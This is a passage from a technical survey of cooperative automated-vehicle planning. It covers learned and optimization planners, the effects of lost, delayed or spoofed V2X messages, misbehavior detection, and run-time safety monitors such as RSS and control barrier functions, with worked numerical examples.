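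UAMP predicts the intent only of human drivers because it assumes that all other automated vehicles follow the same policy as the ego vehicle. Even a vehicle with the same policy may act differently if it sees a different part of the road. The assumption would be false on the street in Austin, where the vehicles belonged to three companies. It would be safer to predict the intent of any vehicle whose policy is unknown, as UAMP does for human drivers.

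### Messages between learned planners

The planner in UNCAP, Bhatt and colleagues' system that combines vehicles' confidence scores, is a general vision-language model with no extra training for driving. The ego vehicle requests detections from nearby vehicles, and its software turns them into short descriptions, for example, of a fast vehicle in the adjacent lane, 6.4 meters away, with a perception confidence of 0.76. The model takes these descriptions and written rules as input and outputs "merge" or "no merge" with a brief reason.

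People can read and audit such messages, but the stated confidence is only the calibrated chance that the detector has identified the type of object correctly. The distance, which matters more for a merge, has no stated uncertainty, although the sample message gives it to 15 decimal places.

In four simulated scenarios, vehicles that communicated completed 89.2% of their routes on average, compared with 39.7% for vehicles that did not. Their driving score, reported earlier, was also higher. Over nine scenarios, the driving score averaged 84.2%. Sending camera images as well as text lowered the score to 69.5%, apparently because the model confused the different views. The score also varied by model: 80.3% with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, 74.5% with GPT-5 and 64.7% with GPT-4o-mini. All of these models are now old, so newer ones may do better.

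Each decision took about 1.5 seconds, of which the model took 1.33. The ego vehicle on the ramp has 1.8 seconds before it can no longer stop comfortably, so it would have time for only one decision. UNCAP limits the problem by using the model only for high-level decisions and leaving moment-to-moment control to faster software. Its rules also forbid merging if no descriptions of other cars arrive, so it does not treat a complete lack of messages as evidence that the road is empty.

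Vehicles can also learn what to send each other. In *IntNet* (Parada, Yu and Angeloudis, 2026), each vehicle predicts what it will observe over the next two steps and shares the probabilities of its own future actions. All the automated vehicles reached their destinations in 93.2% of lane-merging tests, compared with 66.1% for the best method that shared only observations and 10.3% without communication. Predicting more than two steps ahead worsened the results.

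In IntNet's tests at a junction, the share of runs with a collision rose from zero with two vehicles to 5.2% with ten. The tests did not include delays or lost messages. The vehicles exchange observations in a code that their networks learned during training. Another manufacturer's vehicle would need the same network to interpret this code, but it could read a standardized trajectory or a sentence without it.

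### Learned corrections around an optimizer

A planner can combine optimization with a learned policy. The strongest recent example, *CoopDistill* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), tests this combination on merges, roundabouts and junctions without signals. An optimizer first chooses accelerations for all the cooperating vehicles along fixed paths. This can leave vehicles stuck, each waiting for another to clear its path. A learned policy then proposes changes to their acceleration, arrival times and sideways position.

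Every half second, the software simulates both the original plan and the changed one. It accepts the changes only if it predicts that no cooperating vehicle will collide, leave the road or exceed its physical limits. The changes must also bring the group at least as much progress as the original plan and cause no new collisions among human drivers. Otherwise, the vehicles follow the optimizer's plan.

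Training concentrated on scenes where the optimizer failed or caused long delays. Each planner then faced the same 480 cases on each type of road, with between a quarter and all of the vehicles cooperating. The table gives the share of cases in which every vehicle got through safely, and the average delay per vehicle:

| Planner | Merge | Roundabout | Junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-path optimizer | 86.9%, 13.7 s | 71.7%, 30.0 s | 86.9%, 11.5 s |
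| MPC with bargaining | 90.2%, 16.8 s | 98.3%, 22.0 s | 77.1%, 13.0 s |
| Learned policy (MAPPO) | 100%, 12.9 s | 97.1%, 23.5 s | 78.5%, 11.8 s |
| Learned policy (MADQN) | 96.0%, 12.5 s | 98.1%, 20.0 s | 74.8%, 14.0 s |
| CoopDistill | 100%, 10.3 s | 98.8%, 21.8 s | 89.0%, 10.6 s |

The combination had the highest or joint-highest success rate on every type of road, while neither optimizers nor purely learned policies were consistently better than the other. CoopDistill, like both optimizers, had no collisions involving a cooperating vehicle. MADQN had such collisions on every type of road, at rates of up to 1.0%, and MAPPO had them in 0.8% of junction cases. In a separate analysis, the software accepted 69.2% of the learned proposals. The combination succeeded where the optimizer alone failed in 14.3% of cases, and the reverse happened in 1.0%.

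The acceptance check relies on a simulation of the next few seconds to predict how human drivers will respond to each plan, but a real driver may respond differently. Fang and colleagues leave uncertain driver responses and communication delays to future work. DRLACP and UAMP were designed for those conditions, so the success rates are not directly comparable.

### Meeting unfamiliar partners

Many driving policies learn through self-play, in which every vehicle in the simulator runs a copy of the same policy. The copies can settle on arbitrary conventions, such as the northbound vehicle always going first on a narrow street. Such a convention works among the copies but fails when one of them meets a vehicle that learned the opposite. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes the standard test for this problem, cross-play, which pairs separately trained policies.

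Sisask and colleagues trained driving policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and set up 63 encounters between a vehicle on a main road and one behind a stop line on a side road. No vehicles collided, but the vehicle on the main road gave way in 59% of encounters. Hiding the stop line from the policy changed which vehicle yielded in only one encounter. The vehicles, which ran copies of the same policy, had learned an order for yielding that had little to do with the traffic law a human driver would expect them to follow.

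Vehicles driven by the same policies also relied too much on others to cooperate. Sometimes one pulled out to pass while another was coming toward it. Both braked in time, but then neither moved to clear the road, much as in the Austin standoff.

Language models can have conflicting habits too. In an experiment in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), researchers trained one model on US driving rules and another on Indian rules, and both had to make way for an emergency vehicle. They failed to coordinate in 31 of 40 simulations, often because they chose different sides to move to. Since the researchers deliberately gave the models different rules, the experiment does not show how common such conflicts are.

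*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) paired policies from five separate training runs and found that they did about as well with each other as with their own copies. This suggests that random differences in training need not make policies incompatible. However, all five were trained with the same method, whereas policies from different companies would also differ in their rewards, maps and sensors.

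Training can target failures with other kinds of traffic. *CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts with a self-play policy whose failures came mostly from waiting too long. It returns to an earlier moment in a failed run and tries again in styles from cautious to aggressive. It keeps a retry only if the vehicle reaches its goal and causes no other vehicle to crash or leave the road. The policy then learns to imitate these retries. With 1% more training, the policy achieved the best scores in all eight kinds of traffic in a benchmark, including rule-based drivers and replayed recordings. The filter does not count hard braking by other vehicles, so some of the assertiveness the policy learned may force them to brake hard.

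### Learned and optimizing planners compared

Learned policies usually plan faster on the road, but the difference depends on the systems compared. DRLACP was 18 times as fast as cooperative MPC in the same test. However, the distributed optimizer by Bai and colleagues took 86 milliseconds for 20 vehicles, while UNCAP's language model took more than a second. Learning moves much of the computation into training. Sisask and colleagues trained each policy for eight to ten days on a powerful graphics processor, and the training for one policy included the equivalent of 630 years of driving.

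A learned policy can discover maneuvers that an optimizer with fixed paths rules out, as CoopDistill's sideways corrections show. But it may fail on unfamiliar roads. The Tartu policies sometimes stopped halfway through tight turns on maps they had not trained on. Learned policies are also harder to adjust. When rain halves the available braking, an engineer can change one number in an MPC planner, whereas a policy needs retraining unless it trained with many braking limits and receives the current one as an input.

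Optimizers are easier to check than learned policies because software can test each planned trajectory against explicit limits before the vehicle moves. Passing that test proves little, however, if the limits are based on a poor margin, as MUACP's are. With DRLACP, an engineer can inspect the reward and count failures in simulation, but cannot tell from either what the policy will do in a new situation. If each action is checked separately, as with CoopDistill's simulation or the filters described under safety checks, engineers don't have to rely on the network alone.

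## What happens when messages are lost, late or false

Planners that use messages from other vehicles have to stay safe when a message never arrives (packet loss), arrives late (delay) or contains false information. An outage is a period when a link is too poor to carry data at the required rate. *A Survey of Multi-Vehicle Consensus in Uncertain Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Chu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) separates lost and late messages from the uncertainty that traffic itself creates, such as a change in the number of vehicles.

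### The cost of an old message

A car at 30 meters per second moves 6 meters in 0.2 seconds, so a position that is 0.2 seconds old is 6 meters out if the receiver does not correct it. The usual correction assumes that the car has kept its speed, and moves its position forward to match. If the car has been braking since it sent the message, the remaining error is half the deceleration times the square of the message's age:

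| Age of message | Uncorrected error at constant speed | Corrected error if the car brakes at 8 m/s² | Error in speed if it brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 3 m | 0.04 m | 0.8 m/s |
| 0.2 s | 6 m | 0.16 m | 1.6 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 15 m | 1 m | 4 m/s |
| 1 s | 30 m | 4 m | 8 m/s |

Short delays do little harm once the receiver corrects for them. A one-second delay is much worse, because the estimated speed is then 8 meters per second too high and the position error is growing quickly. To make the correction, the receiver also needs to know the message's true age, so senders have to include the time of sending and the vehicles' clocks have to agree.

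A vehicle can miss a few repeats of another vehicle's planned trajectory without harm while the sender is still following it. But if it misses an update after the sender replans, it is left with the wrong plan.

Old information can be worse than none. Bansal and Gangwani (2026), in *AgentComm-Bench*, simulated four agents that searched a grid for objects and shared their detections. The agents scored 95.8% without communication and 14.0% when the shared reports were out of date. Giving older reports less weight did not help, because the agents kept the highest value reported for each cell, much as MUACP keeps the most confident report. A grid is far simpler than traffic, but any system that chooses reports this way needs to delete them once they reach a set age.

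### Independent losses and bursts

The simplest model gives every message the same chance of being lost, regardless of whether the previous one arrived. Zhang and colleagues use it in MUACP, where each link either delivers or fails at each step, and they tested it with up to 90% of messages lost. Even at that rate, with 20 steps a second and independent losses, at least one message would get through in 88% of one-second periods. *An Efficient Safety-oriented Car-following Model for Connected Automated Vehicles Considering Discrete Signals* (2023) also assumes independent losses, and has vehicles keep more space when more than 10% of messages fail.

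In practice, message losses tend to cluster. A truck may block the signal for several seconds, or too many vehicles may be transmitting at once. The way radios share a channel can also cause repeated losses. As *Improving One-Shot Transmission in NR Sidelink Resource Allocation for V2X Communication* (2023) explains, a vehicle picks a time slot and reuses it for several messages. If two vehicles pick the same slot, their messages keep colliding until one switches to another slot. An SAE standard makes vehicles occasionally send a message in a different slot, which limits the longest gap between received messages but leaves both vehicles using the same slot the rest of the time. According to *Interleaved One-shot Semi-Persistent Scheduling for BSM Transmissions in C-V2X Networks* (2021), this remedy becomes less effective as more vehicles interfere.

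*Mobility and Safety Benefits of Connectivity in CACC Vehicle Strings* (2020) describes the Gilbert model, which represents such bursts with a good state in which every message arrives and a bad state in which only some do. Suppose a vehicle sends ten messages a second, the link is bad 10% of the time, nothing arrives while it is bad, and a bad spell lasts one second on average. A silence of at least a second then occurs about every 26 seconds. If each message instead had an independent 10% chance of being lost, such a silence would occur about once in 35 years of continuous driving.

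Zhang and colleagues give the radio channel a memory in DRLACP. Its state g changes at each step according to

g_new = εg_old + √(1 − ε²)e

where e is random. With ε at 0.99 and steps of 0.05 seconds, the correlation is still 0.82 after one second, so a weak signal tends to stay weak. However, the safety distance depends only on the probability of an outage, not on how long one has lasted.

An outage probability doesn't show how long each outage lasts. Kim (2026), in *Outage Analysis of Platoon-Head Selection for Vehicle Platooning in V2X Networks*, calculated a probability of 26.9% when a base station broadcast directly to a five-vehicle platoon. Relaying through a well-placed vehicle cut this to 14.4%, or to 4.6% if the platoon could choose a new relay in every time slot. A probability of 26.9% could mean many brief interruptions or a single 16-minute interruption in an hour. Kim's figures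 are also for a data rate of 50 megabits per second, about 2,000 times what a 300-byte status message sent ten times a second needs.

Sending every message twice helps less when losses come in bursts. In another of Bansal and Gangwani's tests, agents needed messages to know where to go, and 40% of the messages were lost on average. A second copy raised the share of destinations reached from 55% to 86% when losses were independent, but only from 58% to 68% when they came in bursts, because both copies were usually lost together. A copy sent half a second later would be more likely to get through, but its contents would be half a second old.

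*How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data can Improve* (2026) found that an average of 3.4 vehicles reported the same object, which kept the chance of receiving at least one report high. That chance is lower when messages tend to be lost together. Suppose three vehicles report a hidden car and each message has a 30% chance of being lost. If the losses are independent, all three messages are lost 2.7% of the time. If congestion blocks every message 20% of the time, and each message has a 12.5% chance of being lost otherwise, each message's overall chance of loss is still 30%, but all three are lost about 20% of the time.

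When vehicles share maps of neural-network output, a burst of losses leaves a hole in the map. *LR-V2X* (2026) compared scattered losses with a missing rectangle, both at 90% loss, and describes the rectangle as the stricter test for methods that send little data. Scattered losses may leave part of a car's outline, while a hole can remove the whole car. *Temporal Residual Bottleneck for Robust Asynchronous Collaborative Perception* (2026) runs a similar test but states that the test is not a calibrated model of a radio channel.

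### A platoon that misses the braking message

The longest gap between received messages can matter more than the average loss rate. *A Simulation Framework with Guaranteed Error Bounds for Safety and Fuel-Efficiency Analysis* (2025) modeled ten vehicles traveling at 30 meters per second, about 18 meters apart. Each follower had access to its own gap and received the commanded acceleration of the vehicle ahead every 0.1 seconds. When a message was missing, the follower kept using the last one it had received. The leader then braked gently, at up to 1.2 m/s².

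In one test, messages failed in a regular pattern, with seven lost after each one that arrived (an 87.5% loss). In another, 80% failed at random. With the same control settings, the regular pattern caused no collisions, but random losses caused collisions in a few of 10,000 runs. Most of the random-loss runs kept more than 8 meters between vehicles. The regular pattern was probably safer because it never left more than 0.8 seconds between messages. With other settings, even the regular pattern led to collisions when the time gap between vehicles was below 0.675 to 0.75 seconds.

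*Impact of Communication Loss on MPC based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (2021) found that longer gaps between vehicles improved string stability under random message losses, though longer gaps also reduce road capacity. Another remedy is for followers to stop using the old command, which they never did in the simulation.

### Falling back in steps

A vehicle that loses contact does not have to give up all cooperation at once. It can step down as its information gets worse:

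| The vehicle relies on | It steps down when |
|---|---|
| An agreed maneuver | Confirmations stop, or the partner withdraws |
| The other vehicle's shared intent | The plan is too old, or sensors contradict it |
| Its own sensors | They cannot see enough for the current gap or speed |
| A wider gap or a stop | (last step) |

*Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control for Connected Autonomous Vehicles by Factoring Communication-Related Constraints* (2018) applies this idea to a platoon. A follower uses messages from the two vehicles ahead. If one stops transmitting, the follower uses messages from the other, and if both stop, it uses only its own sensors. *A LiDAR-Driven Fallback Longitudinal Controller for Safer Following in Sudden Braking Scenarios* (2025) notes that some platoon controllers allow for delay but not for a complete loss of communication. MUACP has a separate check that switches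 to braking or car-following if it predicts a collision.

*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) distinguishes fallbacks that stop the vehicle, keep it running with reduced performance, or keep it running fully on redundant equipment. A second radio would protect against a broken antenna, but not against a truck or a crowded channel that blocks both radios.

It is hard to decide how long a vehicle should wait before stepping down. With ten messages a second and 10% independent losses, a vehicle that waits for three missed messages in a row will step down about every two minutes. One that waits for five will step down about every three hours, but unseen braking could have added a meter of error by then. When losses come in the bursts described above, the intervals are 12 and 15 seconds, so waiting longer barely reduces how often the vehicle steps down. A vehicle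 on such a link should keep a gap that suits its own sensors until the link has been steady for some time.

### Why the change is hazardous

A vehicle that switches to its own sensors needs a longer gap to the vehicle ahead than the one it has been keeping. *Resilient Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control for Autonomous Vehicles Using Machine Learning* (2021) cites a system that keeps a gap of 0.55 seconds with cooperation and 1.2 seconds without it. At 30 meters per second, these gaps are 16.5 and 36 meters. A follower driving 2 meters per second slower than its leader needs about ten seconds to open the additional 19.5 meters.

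Suppose the leader brakes hard at the start of those ten seconds. If the follower brakes equally hard 0.5 seconds later, it uses up 15 meters of the 16.5-meter gap. If it responds after 0.6 seconds, the vehicles collide. Braking sharply to open the gap sooner would shift the danger to the vehicle behind the follower.

The problem is larger when a whole platoon loses contact at once. In a platoon of ten, the nine gaps have to grow by a total of 175 meters. To do this in ten seconds, each vehicle would have to drive about 2 meters per second slower than the one ahead, so the last would be doing 12 meters per second (43 km/h) on a highway. If the last vehicle drives only 2 meters per second slower than the first, widening the gaps takes almost a minute and a half. Platoons therefore need to start widening their gaps when message losses begin to rise, while the vehicles can still coordinate.

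The planner that takes over also has to be ready. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) considers a vehicle whose planning runs on a remote computer. The vehicle keeps its local planner loaded but inactive, and sets it up in advance to respond correctly as soon as it takes over.

### A signed message can still be false

A digital signature is a code that a sender computes from a message with a secret key. Receivers check it with a matching public key, which a certificate links to an approved sender. A valid signature shows that the message came from the holder of the secret key and that nobody has changed it since, but it does not show that the contents are true.

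*CATS* (2025) distinguishes between false data from a malicious participant and false data from a badly calibrated lidar in shared perception. Some systems use traceable identities so that authorities can later review a suspect vehicle's messages. That may deter attacks, but the review comes too late to help a car decide whether to brake.

Unintentional errors can look much like attacks. *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data can Improve* found that satellite positioning errors alone could create "ghost" vehicles. If a message places a car several meters from where the ego vehicle's sensors detect it, the software may conclude that there are two cars. One noisy scenario produced four ghosts on average.

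### Checking messages against other evidence

Misbehavior detection checks whether messages are physically plausible and agree with the ego vehicle's sensors and with other senders. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026) lists typical test cases from VeReMi, a standard dataset, including random positions, random speeds, positions with a constant offset, and correct messages that the sender deliberately delays. A message is easy to reject if it puts a car 100 meters from where it was a tenth of a second earlier. But messages with a constant offset or delay may look consistent, so the receiver needs data from a sensor or another sender to detect the error.

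*Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) notes that much of this research measures only whether software detects the false messages, not how the vehicle then moves. One exception is a project at Ohio State University with funding from the US Department of Transportation. *Misbehavior Detection in Uncertainty Aware Object Level Cooperative Perception for Motion Planning* (Redmill and Srinivasan, 2025) combined misbehavior detection with an MPC planner and tested them in simulation.

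In their system, each vehicle broadcasts the objects it has detected and the area it sees as empty. The software first looks for an object that one sender reports where another sees empty road. It then compares the reports with the ego vehicle's own view, which it always trusts. Each sender starts with a trust score t of 0.7. After a contradiction, the score becomes

t_new = αt + (1 − α)pt

where p is below 1 and α, between 0 and 1, smooths the change. After a consistent report, the smaller of t/p and 0.9 takes the place of pt. A sender whose score falls below 0.5 is excluded permanently. With invented settings of p = 0.8 and α = 0.5, each contradiction lowers the score by 10%, so exclusion takes four contradictions from 0.7, but six from 0.9. A sender that behaves well at first can therefore mislead others for longer.

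### The spoofed car at the intersection

The main test took place at a four-way intersection with four connected vehicles, including the ego vehicle and one attacker. The ego vehicle planned to turn right, but a stopped car without a radio was hidden in its path. An honest vehicle reported this car. The attacker reported a nonexistent second car just beyond it, which the ego vehicle would have had to take extra steps to avoid.

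At first the attacker was the only sender within range, so its trust score rose. When another vehicle came within range, the reports began to conflict and the score fell. The software flagged the attacker before the ego vehicle reached the intersection. The ego vehicle then steered around the real car and completed its turn, as it had in a test without an attacker.

In a separate test at a T-junction, the software first flagged the attacker as suspicious at 6.3 seconds and excluded it at about 7 seconds. With a threshold of 0.3 instead of 0.5, the attacker's score recovered for a while because a passing car blocked an honest witness's view. The score began to fall again only when a second honest vehicle arrived.

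These tests show that one honest witness with an overlapping view can be enough to expose a fake car. Redmill and Srinivasan expect that detecting an attack that hides a real car would take at least two honest witnesses. Their software usually missed position errors below 0.4 meters, and it sometimes flagged honest vehicles at the busy T-junction. They give no statistics from repeated runs at the intersection, so the software's success rate there is unknown.

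They also assumed that all messages were synchronized. On a real road, if a car traveling at 10 meters per second sends its position and the message arrives half a second late, that position is off by 5 meters, perhaps at a spot where another vehicle sees empty road. Delays on a congested channel could therefore make honest senders look like attackers.

### Ignoring true warnings and braking for false ones

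Stricter checks reject more false warnings but also more true ones. Suppose 1% of warnings are false, and a detector rejects 90% of the false ones and 5% of the true ones. Out of 10,000 warnings, it rejects 90 false ones and 495 true ones, so about 85% of the rejected warnings are true. Permanently excluding the senders of rejected warnings would also discard true warnings they send later.

A vehicle can respond to an unconfirmed warning by slowing gently, instead of ignoring it or braking hard. In the earlier example of a bend, the ego vehicle approaches at 25 meters per second and can see a stopped car only from 50 meters away. If a warning arrives when the ego vehicle is 150 meters from the car, slowing at 1.5 m/s² brings it down to 18 meters per second by the 50-meter point. It can then stop in about 36 meters, including half a second to react. If the road is clear, slowing down delays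 the vehicle by about 1.3 seconds.

In a platoon, a follower 16.5 meters behind its leader has to act on a braking message at once and check it with sensors afterward. If the message proves false after half a second, braking at 8 m/s² will have slowed the follower by 4 m/s, which the vehicles behind must be able to handle safely. Ignoring a true message for the same half second would use up nearly the whole gap.

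The harm a false message can do also depends on how the vehicle responds to it. A false report of an obstacle usually causes a delay, although sudden braking can cause a crash. A false report that a hidden lane is empty can send the ego vehicle into another car. It is therefore reasonable for the ego vehicle to slow down based on one sender's report, but to require stronger evidence, such as its own view or confirmation from an independent source, before entering a space that a message describes as clear.

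## Safety checks while driving

A run-time monitor is a program, simpler than the planner, that checks each plan before the vehicle carries it out and replaces any plan that fails. For example, CoopDistill simulates each proposed change, and MUACP switches to braking before a predicted collision. Stricter monitors come with a proof that, under certain assumptions, the vehicle will not cause a collision whatever its planner proposes.

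### A monitor between planner and controls

Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, describe a monitor that repeats four steps:

1. It receives a trajectory from the planner.
2. It calculates every place that other road users could legally reach over the next few seconds.
3. It keeps the first part of the trajectory and adds an emergency maneuver, such as a stop on the shoulder.
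4. If the combination avoids all those places, the vehicle starts to follow it and stores it. Otherwise, the vehicle carries out the emergency maneuver it stored in the previous cycle.

The stored maneuver allows for anything the others might legally do, so it remains safe when the monitor cannot find a new one. The vehicle keeps it in a separate memory in case the main computer fails. Prototypes of the monitor have only a few thousand lines of code, so engineers can prove that they meet their specification. Engineers can then change the planner without recertifying it. *SanDRA* (2025) applies a similar check to a language model's driving decisions.

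The proof applies only if certain conditions hold. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026), which applies the same principle to hidden areas, requires that the vehicle start in a safe state and that the calculated places include everywhere others could go. The monitor also needs sensors that detect each object as it comes into view and brakes that perform as modeled. These conditions are easier to examine than a neural network.

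### A formula for following distance

The best-known set of rules for such monitors is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed it at Mobileye, a driver-assistance company. RSS turns common-sense rules, such as not hitting anyone from behind, into formulas. The minimum distance from the front of one vehicle to the rear of the vehicle ahead is

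d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_r) − v_f² / (2b_f)

or zero if the result is negative. The terms are:

- v_r and v_f, the speeds of the rear and front vehicles
- ρ, the time the rear vehicle takes to respond when the front one brakes
- a, the most the rear vehicle might accelerate during that time
- b_r, the least braking that the rear vehicle will then apply
- b_f, the hardest braking expected of the front vehicle

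The first two terms give the distance the rear vehicle covers before it responds, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term subtracts the front vehicle's braking distance.

Suppose both vehicles are moving at 25 m/s, the response takes 1 second, and the rear vehicle might accelerate at 2 m/s² during that second. If the rear vehicle brakes at 4 m/s² and the front one at 8 m/s², the minimum distance is 25 + 1 + 91.1 − 39.1 = 78 meters.

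When the gap falls below the minimum, the rear vehicle must start braking at b_r or harder within the response time and continue until the gap is safe again or the vehicle has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a vehicle following this rule never hits the one in front if the front vehicle does not reverse or brake harder than b_f. In *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, Hasuo (2022) describes such rules as pairs of assumptions and guarantees.

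The rear vehicle cannot know how hard an unfamiliar car can brake. If it allowed for unlimited braking, the formula would treat every car ahead as stationary and require a gap of 117 meters in this example. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set reasonable values. Standard 2846 from the engineering association IEEE (2022) defines a minimum set of assumptions about other road users that developers of safety models must consider. In 2025, the standard's working group published guidance on applying it. The group later reported that an amendment in May 2026 added scenarios and types of road user (IEEE, 2026).

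### What a short gap depends on

Cooperation can change three of the values in the formula:

| Response time | Follower brakes at | Leader brakes at up to | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 78.1 m |
| 0.1 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 42.8 m |
| 0.1 s | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 16.4 m |
| 0.1 s | 6 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 3.3 m |

A prompt braking message reduces the required following gap by 35 meters, and confirming that the follower has better brakes reduces it by another 26. The leader's commitment to brake no harder than 6 m/s² reduces it by a further 13. If the leader instead brakes at 8 m/s², the follower needs a gap of 16.4 meters but has only 3.3. The vehicles collide about 1.5 seconds later, with the follower moving 3.8 m/s faster than the leader.

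The promise to brake no harder than 6 m/s² also lengthens the leader's stopping distance. At 25 m/s, it needs 52 meters to stop, compared with 39 if it brakes at 8 m/s². If an obstacle appears 45 meters ahead, the leader has to either hit it or break its promise. It can avoid this choice only by planning for the weaker braking in advance, either by keeping more space in front of it or by driving more slowly where it can't see far ahead.

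*CADET* (2026) provides some evidence that a short response time is valuable. It compared a follower that received a braking message with one that relied on image recognition. The follower that received the message avoided a collision at every message delay tested. The one using image recognition kept a safe margin at 20 mph, but at 40 and 60 mph it came within 10 meters of the leader before it began to brake. However, it sent its images to a remote computer for analysis, so the test probably overstates the advantage of messaging over onboard sensors.

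### Reachable sets and a stored stop

A road user's reachable set is the set of places it could reach by a given time. As in the merge, these sets grow quickly, so most plans would be rejected if the whole planned trajectory had to avoid them. A monitor therefore checks only the part that the vehicle will carry out before it could switch to its emergency maneuver.

Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 15 m/s toward a stationary obstacle 100 meters away. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 4 m/s², it needs 32.6 meters to stop. It can follow any plan that keeps this speed for just under 4.5 seconds, even one that ignores the obstacle, and still stop in time.

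In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff tested a safety monitor in 127 drives with a BMW. In one experiment, they deliberately used a bad planner that chose random speeds and weaved from side to side. The car accelerated toward a foam dummy until the monitor took over and stopped it just in front. In another experiment, the car swerved onto the shoulder to avoid a simulated car that cut in and braked. The car avoided a collision in every drive, but the traffic situations were simple and some of the other road users were simulated.

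To see how often the monitor would intervene in ordinary traffic, Pek and Althoff recorded four trips by a human driver near Munich and ran the checks on the recordings. On the trip with the most interventions, 101 of 6,157 checks failed, or 1.64%. They judged 47 of these failures justified, mostly because the driver was too close to the car ahead. The other 54 were false alarms, including 33 that occurred because the software did not know the right-of-way rules. The longest false alarm would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%.

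This rate is low per check, but it amounts to more than four failed checks a minute on a 23-minute trip. Several consecutive failures could belong to one event, however. Of the 47 justified failures, 18 occurred because the data were too uncertain to rule out danger, so the car was not necessarily in danger.

*Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (Gould, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner that calculates reachable sets while driving. It avoids the heavy advance computation of an earlier planner that performed about as well. The new planner cut safety violations by more than 99% in a racing simulation and drove a model racecar without a crash.

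### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function takes a different approach, limiting how quickly a vehicle may approach danger. It is a formula h that is positive when the vehicle is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The monitor allows only controls that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. The safety margin h can shrink quickly while it is large, but must shrink more slowly near the limit and not at all once it reaches zero. If the planner's command breaks this rule, the monitor substitutes the closest command that satisfies it.

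For example, let h be the gap minus the distance that the follower covers in one second, and let α be 0.5. The follower's acceleration must then be no more than

(leader's speed − follower's speed) + 0.5h

Suppose the follower is driving at 25 m/s and the leader at 23 m/s. At a gap of 30 meters, h is 5, so the follower may accelerate at up to 0.5 m/s². If the planner requests 1.5 m/s², the request is reduced to 0.5. At 26 meters, h is 1 and the follower must brake at 1.5 m/s² or harder. But if the leader were driving at only 13 m/s at that distance, the rule would require braking at 11.5 m/s², more than most cars can manage. Engineers therefore have to choose h so that the vehicle can always brake as hard as the rule requires.

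In *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*, Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022) tested the method on a full-size truck without a trailer. It worked in simulation, but the real truck failed to keep a safe distance when the vehicle ahead braked hard, because its brakes did not respond as the model predicted. After they measured the difference and added a margin for it, the truck stayed within its safety limits.

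The size of the breach depends on the error. In the example above, if the follower's brakes always deliver 0.5 m/s² less than commanded, h can settle at −1 meter instead of zero. The monitor can correct for this by requesting 0.5 m/s² more braking, but only if engineers know how large the error can be.

Barrier functions can also cover groups of vehicles. In *Distributed Predictive Control Barrier Functions* (2026), miniature race cars joined a moving platoon, reducing some gaps to below the safe distance. An ordinary monitor would have found no permitted command, but the paper's monitor steered the platoon back to safe gaps. *Leveraging Cooperative Connected Automated Vehicles for Mixed Traffic Safety* (2024) presents a method that protects human drivers between two automated vehicles by keeping enough total space between the two. This rule limits the difference between the automated vehicles'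 accelerations, so those vehicles have to calculate their commands together. If they cannot, the method drops the rule, and the human drivers lose that protection.

### Certificates with conditions

Vehicles need to determine which safety guarantees they can rely on at a given moment. An ordinary safety certificate covers a fixed product, but the safety of a platoon depends on which vehicles are in it and how well their radios and brakes work. *Digital Dependability Identities* (2021) describes conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts, for systems like this. Each certificate lists several guarantees and the conditions for each, in a form that software can evaluate during operation. Experts approve the list in advance, and the vehicle checks which conditions currently hold. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024) illustrates the idea with cooperating equipment from different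 manufacturers.

A certificate for a follower at 25 m/s might look like this:

| Minimum gap | Conditions |
|---|---|
| 3.3 m | The leader has agreed to a limit of 6 m/s², the follower can brake at 6, and messages let it respond within 0.1 s |
| 17 m | The braking conditions are the same, but the follower relies on its own sensors and responds within 0.5 s |
| 78 m | There is no agreement, and the cautious values from the first example apply |

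The 3.3-meter gap in the first row depends on messages continuing to arrive. If they stop, the follower needs 17 meters and cannot open that gap at once. To stay safe, it would have to treat missing messages as a sign that the vehicle ahead is braking. With ten messages a second and a gap of 10 meters, it could wait until the third missed message before braking hard. But with the independent 10% losses considered earlier, it would miss three in a row about every two minutes. Unless the link is much more reliable than that, 17 meters is the more realistic minimum.

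The conditions also need their own safety margins. In *A Simulation Framework with Guaranteed Error Bounds for Safety and Fuel-Efficiency Analysis*, the smallest gap in a simulated platoon dropped suddenly with a small increase in the share of lost messages. A certificate should therefore withdraw permission for short gaps well before message loss reaches that level. Braking ability can also change. If the follower can brake at only 4 m/s² on a wet road while the leader can still brake at 6 m/s², the minimum gap rises from 3.3 to 30 meters.

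In *Provably Correct Safety Protocol for Cooperative Platooning*, Mair and Althoff (2023) show how vehicles can safely change a promised braking limit. A follower assumes that the vehicle ahead can brake at 12 m/s² until the two have connected and exchanged their actual limits. For example, a truck that can brake at 5 m/s² follows one that can brake at 6 m/s², both traveling at 25 m/s. With a 0.1-second response and no measurement errors, the follower needs a gap of at least about 39 meters before it learns the other truck's limit and 13 meters afterward. If both then agree to brake at no more than 5 m/s², the minimum gap falls to 2.5 meters.

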